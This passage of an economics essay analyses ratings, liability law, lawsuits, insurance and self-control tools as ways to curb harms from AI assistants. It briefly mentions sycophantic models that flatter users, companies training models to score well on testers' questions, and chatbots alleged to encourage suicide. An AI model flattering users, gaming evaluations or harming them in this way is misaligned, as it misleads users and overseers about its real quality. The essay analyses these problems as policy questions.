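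The estimated 20 percent fall in hospital admissions did not hold up when Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined it with more data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. The original estimate came from comparing Los Angeles with the rest of California. But the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before the cards arrived, so illness there was likely to fall afterwards anyway. When Ho and colleagues applied the same method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect.

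Their criticism is about illness, so diners may still have cared about the grades. But higher inspection scores are weaker evidence of cleaner kitchens than they seem, because inspectors can give higher scores to kitchens that haven't improved. According to the Transparency Policy Project, Ho's research also found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

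AI ratings could go wrong in the same way. If testers graded assistants for sycophancy, companies would probably earn better grades within months, but it would take years to learn whether users had kept more of their friends.

Leslie doubted that grades would work as well for every product. In an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), he imagines a report card for health maintenance organizations, a type of US health insurer. Some patients want the cheapest plan and others want the best care, so one grade would not mean the same thing to both. The insurers might also change their behaviour to suit the grading criteria, even if the criteria were wrong. AI assistants are more like health insurers than restaurants in both respects. Diners all want to avoid salmonella, but people disagree about how blunt an assistant should be, and a company can train its model on the kinds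 of question that testers ask.

Crash tests avoid the first of these problems, since everyone wants to survive a crash. The US government has published crash-test results for new cars since the late 1970s, and most new cars now earn four or five stars out of five. Cars may have become safer, manufacturers may have designed them to do well on the test, or both.

Security labels for connected devices, such as cameras and routers, show buyers which precautions the manufacturer took, although nobody can say how much harm those precautions will prevent. Singapore's scheme has four levels, and the lowest covers basic precautions such as unique default passwords and software updates. A similar label for AI could certify that a company had tested a model for sycophancy before release. OpenAI had no formal test for sycophancy when it launched its flattering update in April 2025.

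The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, has already graded AI companies on their safety practices, and Common Sense Media publishes ratings for parents on the risks of AI products. But people have to look these ratings up, and probably few do. Most users in Zou's survey did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations, which they could have looked up in its privacy policy.

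People are much more likely to see an app's age rating, but it is a poor guide to long-run harm and may not even be a reliable guide to age. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that several US states allege that the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app were part of a façade of safety.

Even a perfect rating that everyone read would not help users whose β is below 0.8, who would still pick A.

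### Liability

A company that has to compensate the people it harms has a reason to be careful even if no customers leave. Suppose that making an assistant safe costs $2 per user, and that an unsafe version does $50,000 of harm to one user in 1,000, an average of $50 per user. If every victim wins full compensation after five years, and the company discounts money by 10 percent a year, the future payments cost it about $30 per user in today's terms, so it will spend the $2 to make the assistant safe.

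Victims still have to prove that the assistant caused the harm. If only one in 20 can, the expected cost of liability falls to about $1.50 per user, and the company saves money by leaving the product unsafe. Liability can work even if only a few victims win their cases, whereas reputation works only if customers find out and leave. But liability does little about a friendship that ended after months of bad advice, because the victim may never suspect the assistant, let alone prove that it contributed.

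#### Who should pay

When a professional relies on AI, a court could hold either the professional or the AI company responsible. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models this choice. In one example, a lawyer asks an AI system whether to take a case to trial or settle it. The system sometimes hallucinates, and then its answer is no better than a coin toss. The lawyer can check the answer, but checking takes effort and catches only some hallucinations. The company can spend money on accuracy, but the lawyer can't see how much it has spent.

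Suppose a trial would do the client $100,000 of harm in 40 percent of cases, and the system recommends a trial half the time when it hallucinates. An uncaught hallucination then does an average of $20,000 of harm (0.5 × 0.4 × $100,000). How much the company gains from accuracy depends on who pays for that harm.

| Who pays for the harm | Does the lawyer check? | What the company saves per case if it cuts hallucinations by one percentage point |
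|---|---|---|
| The lawyer | Yes or no | $0 |
| The AI company | No | $200 |
| The AI company | Yes, and catches three quarters | $50 |

If the lawyer pays for mistakes, she checks as much as she should. But the company then spends nothing on accuracy, because she can't see the improvement and so won't pay more for it. If the company pays, it invests in accuracy, but the lawyer may check too little because the company covers her mistakes.

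De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the lawyer should be liable only where her checking is critical, and that the company should be liable once the technology is accurate enough not to need checking. In their model, a somewhat more accurate system may lead experts to stop checking while checking is still worthwhile. Experts who catch more hallucinations also reduce the company's reason to prevent them, as the last row of the table shows.

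Someone who asks an AI about a quarrel can hardly check the answer, so the same reasoning favours making the company pay. But in the model, everyone can recognise the harm once it has happened, and courts would find that much harder with a lost friendship than with a lost case.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software and AI systems as products and makes their producers strictly liable, so victims do not have to prove the producer was at fault. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, so a user whose dependence on a chatbot became a diagnosed illness might have a claim, but a programmer who had only lost her skills probably would not. De Chiara and colleagues note that the EU also withdrew a broader proposal, the AI Liability Directive,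 which would have presumed that operators of AI systems were at fault for a wide range of damage.

#### The American lawsuits so far

*ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court records published by an app maker, reports that no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by October 25, 2026. The most important ruling came in May 2025, in a case Megan Garcia brought against the maker of Character.AI, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son died. A federal judge in Florida let most of the claims go forward and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She also held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app, such as missing age checks and reporting tools, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

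If other courts draw the same line, companies may find it easier to reduce their legal risk by adding features than by changing what their models say. A missing age check is clearly part of the design, but a flattering answer is harder to classify. A company can call it an expression of ideas, while a victim can argue that the company trained the model to flatter.

Garcia's case will not resolve the question, because the parties settled and she permanently withdrew the suit in October 2026. Several other families settled with the same defendants. Moen notes that the terms are not in the court record, so other companies cannot tell from the record how much carelessness costs.

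OpenAI faces many more suits. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that one San Francisco judge is overseeing 33 of them. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, so it falls outside product liability law and its stricter standards. The families argue that OpenAI made defective design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy before safety. One father says that his family had not worried about ChatGPT, and that his son would never have used it if he had known of a risk. If that is right, the family made its choice without knowing the risk, and a credible warning might have changed it.

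AI companies also have fewer legal defences than social media companies had. Section 230, a US law, protects online platforms from liability for what other people post. De Chiara and colleagues consider it unclear whether this protection covers answers that an AI system generates itself, but *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have rejected this defence for chatbots.

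#### Suits over safety claims

State governments have sued OpenAI on different grounds. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight states filed suits on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the states' main charge in the October suits is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about the safety of its products. Most of the examples involve physical danger, such as chatbots encouraging suicide or giving bad medical advice. But the states also allege harm to critical thinking, and they cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI tried to manipulate users and make them dependent. A single user would struggle to prove these long-run harms. By late October, no court had ruled on any of the suits.

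Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that on the same day, the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. It also planned to make top executives testify. Such an inquiry can uncover internal evidence that no customer could obtain, though it may end without any penalty.

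Penalties for false safety claims would help an honest competitor. At present the maker of A can advertise its assistant as safe as easily as the maker of B. If false claims risked a large fine, only a company with a safe product could afford to call it safe, and buyers would have more reason to believe the claim. Companies might also respond by making vaguer claims, or none, and then buyers would learn less than before.

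A lawsuit against OpenAI in a Florida federal court also tests whether liability covers harm to people other than the user. A woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI says it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If courts accept that argument, liability will do much less to correct externalities than economists hope.

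#### When the damage is larger than the firm

Shavell (1986) argues in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a firm with $30,000 treats an accident that does $100,000 of damage as if it did only $30,000, because the firm can't pay more than it has. He gives the example of an electric company with assets of $100 million, which might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, since the company itself can't lose more than $100 million.

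Suppose a precaution costs $500 and cuts the chance of a $100,000 accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. It prevents $1,000 of expected harm, so it is worth taking. The table shows the firm's own expected cost, including the precaution.

| What the firm can pay | When it is liable | Cost without the precaution | Cost with it | Does it take the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Whenever it causes harm | $2,000 | $1,500 | Yes |
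| $30,000 | Whenever it causes harm | $600 | $800 | No |
| $30,000 | Only if it was careless | $600 | $500 | Yes |
| $20,000 | Only if it was careless | $400 | $500 | No |

The third row shows why Shavell finds the problem less severe when firms are liable only for carelessness. A careful firm then escapes liability completely, which is a bigger reward than a lower chance of paying damages. Strict liability, the EU's approach, does not offer that reward. But a court applying a negligence rule has to know what careful AI development looks like, and experts still disagree about that.

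Character.AI may be a real example of the limit. Its maker filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, one day after a referee approved individual settlements with families. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million and an opening bid of $20 million from Disney. If that $20 million were all the company had, its creditors would get less than 40 cents on the dollar. The families may do better, since Google was also a defendant and has far more money, but nobody outside the settlement knows who is paying.

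Character.ai's chief executive blamed the bankruptcy on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Law360 reports that the company also blamed high development costs. Lawsuits may therefore have been only part of the cause, so the bankruptcy doesn't prove that the law punishes careless companies.

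Small companies reach the limit most easily. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies Shavell's argument to AI legal services. The providers are often start-ups with little money, and they often also limit their liability in their terms of service. For a company as large as OpenAI or Google, the limit hardly matters in a single wrongful-death case but would matter a great deal in a catastrophe.

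### Business buyers and insurers

Companies that buy AI for their staff can see harms that individuals miss. If a careful comparison of several models costs $50,000, an employer with 10,000 workers pays $5 per worker, but no individual would commission one. A trainee who can't debug a program may think she is just slow, but a manager who sees the same weakness in most of this year's trainees has reason to suspect the AI assistant.

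Businesses can also lose money when AI makes mistakes in front of their customers. In Tsoy's model, this gives them a reason to invest in safety, at least against accidents that raise their own costs. A lawyer who is liable for bad advice has a similar reason to prefer a system that rarely invents cases.

Business customers' requests so far suggest that they mainly want protection for themselves. Anthropic's Daniela Amodei says that they dislike models that make things up. But customers also pressed Anthropic about how often its models refused requests, and they still wanted the model it had held back because of its potential for cyberwarfare. A false answer hurts the business that relies on it, while a safeguard against cyberattacks mostly protects other people and sometimes gets in the customer's way. This evidence comes largely from one company and partly from its own executives, so it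 can't show how most businesses choose.

The threat of lawsuits can give AI companies a reason to protect people who aren't their customers. In 2023, Microsoft promised to protect paying customers who were sued for copyright infringement over what its AI software produced. Copyright holders were not party to any sale, but customers feared their lawsuits, so Microsoft could gain by removing that fear. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can attract users and also commit Microsoft to spending more on avoiding infringement, since it will now pay for failures. No comparable threat of lawsuits protects a worker's friend if the worker's AI assistant gives bad advice about a quarrel between them.

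Employers may neglect even their own staff's long-run interests. If a trainee programmer's loss of skill takes two years to show, and half of all trainees leave before then, the employer bears at most half the harm. The trainees who leave and their next employers bear the rest. An employer who expects AI to do the debugging by then may ignore the lost skill entirely.

#### What an insurer adds

Insurance makes managers notice rare risks they would otherwise ignore, because it turns a possible future loss into a yearly bill. A company with a 1-in-500 annual chance of a $10 million claim would pay a premium of about $20,000, before the insurer's own costs. If better testing halved the risk, and the insurer could see this, the premium would fall to $10,000.

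A firm that can't pay for the harm it might cause has little reason to buy this insurance. In Shavell's example, the firm with $30,000 would spend 70% of its premium covering the $70,000 it could never pay anyway. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a 2025 paper about frontier AI, concludes that such firms have to be required to buy insurance. It cites research on environmental liability that found strong evidence that firms with too few assets took less care, and some evidence that compulsory insurance helped.

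Compulsory insurance has drawbacks too. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) shows that compulsory insurance improves care when insurers can observe how careful a firm is, but weakens it when they can't. In the example with the $500 precaution, an insurer that could see the precaution would cut the premium from $2,000 to $1,000, so the firm would take the precaution. An insurer that couldn't see it would charge the same either way, so the firm wouldn't spend the $500. The requirement can also keep small firms with worthwhile products out of the market.

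Insurers may struggle to tell how careful AI developers are. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper, expects AI insurance to develop as cyber insurance did, from broad, expensive policies to specialised ones that reward particular security measures. But the paper also cites evidence that cyber insurers have found it hard to tell which measures reduce risk most, even with increasingly detailed questionnaires. AI insurers have a shorter record of past claims to learn from, and the models change faster. Ralston's fund has invested in The AI Underwriting Company, a start-up that is trying to write standards for insuring AI agents.

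Insurers also price only the harms that someone can claim for. They will ignore a slow loss of skill for the same reason that courts do. Anthropic has warned shareholders that the insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident, which suggests that insurance, too, will not cover the largest externalities.

### Tools for self-control

None of these changes directly helps a user who knows that a quick answer will hurt him later but wants it anyway. He needs something that changes the choice when he is tempted. AI companies can offer break reminders, usage limits, or a mode that serves longer-term goals, such as the coaching mode proposed by Anderson and colleagues. ChatGPT already suggests breaks during long sessions.

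A reminder helps people who have lost track of time, but it does less for present-biased people because it asks them to decide in the moment, when their bias affects the choice. The user with β at 0.7 would choose the careful assistant for next week, but he prefers the quick one by 6.5 to 6 when choosing for right now, even after a reminder. A better tool would ask him on Sunday how he wants to use the assistant during the week, and then hold him to his answer.

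Limits that people set in advance reduce social media use, as Allcott and colleagues found in their phone experiment, but it is hard to get people to ask for them. Suppose one subscription includes both assistants as modes, and the user can lock the quick mode. Each day the lock stops her from using the quick mode, she gains 1 unit, because the careful mode gives 6 units over the long run and the quick one gives 5. If she expects to give in only one day in ten without the lock, she values it at 0.1 units a day and will refuse it if it is even slightly annoying. If she would actually give in nine days in ten, the lock is worth 0.9 units a day.

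So demand for the tool may be lowest among the users who need it most, and charging for it would probably put off many of the others, as it did in the Berkeley experiment. A company that offers strict limits as an optional extra will mainly attract people who already know they have trouble with self-control.

Showing people their own records might make them less naive. Most of the people who let Cheng and colleagues classify their chat histories were surprised by the results. A company that already stores the conversations could produce a monthly summary of this kind cheaply, though nobody has shown that people keep acting on such summaries for long.

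#### Making the careful mode the default

A company could also make the careful mode the default and add a short wait or an extra click to the quick mode. For the user with β at 0.7, any inconvenience worth more than half a unit would be enough to keep him in the careful mode. People with a good reason to want a quick answer could still get one. A naive user would not object when he signed up, since he expects to use the careful mode anyway.

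Later, when the user is impatient, he can switch to a rival's app on the same phone. If opening that app takes 0.3 units of effort, the rival's quick mode is worth 6.2 to him, still more than the careful mode's 6. The company can't keep him in careful mode, however inconvenient it makes its own quick mode. But a user with a β of 0.75, the average that Cheung and colleagues found for non-monetary rewards, needs only a little over 0.25 units of inconvenience to stay with the careful mode, and the company can impose that much without sending him to the rival. A gentle default could therefore work for many moderately tempted users but lose the most tempted ones, who are also likely to be the heaviest users.

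A company could more easily add such a default if its rivals had to do the same. Courts could bring this about by treating the lack of a reasonable limit as a design defect for which companies are liable. The judge in Garcia's case was willing to consider treating missing age checks this way.

Someone other than the user can also make the choice. A parent can set limits on a child's account, and an employer can give trainees a mode that makes them attempt the code first. Both decide in advance and do not feel the user's temptation. The employer has reason to do this only if trainees are likely to stay long enough for their skills to matter. An adult who talks to an assistant alone in the evening usually has nobody else to set limits.
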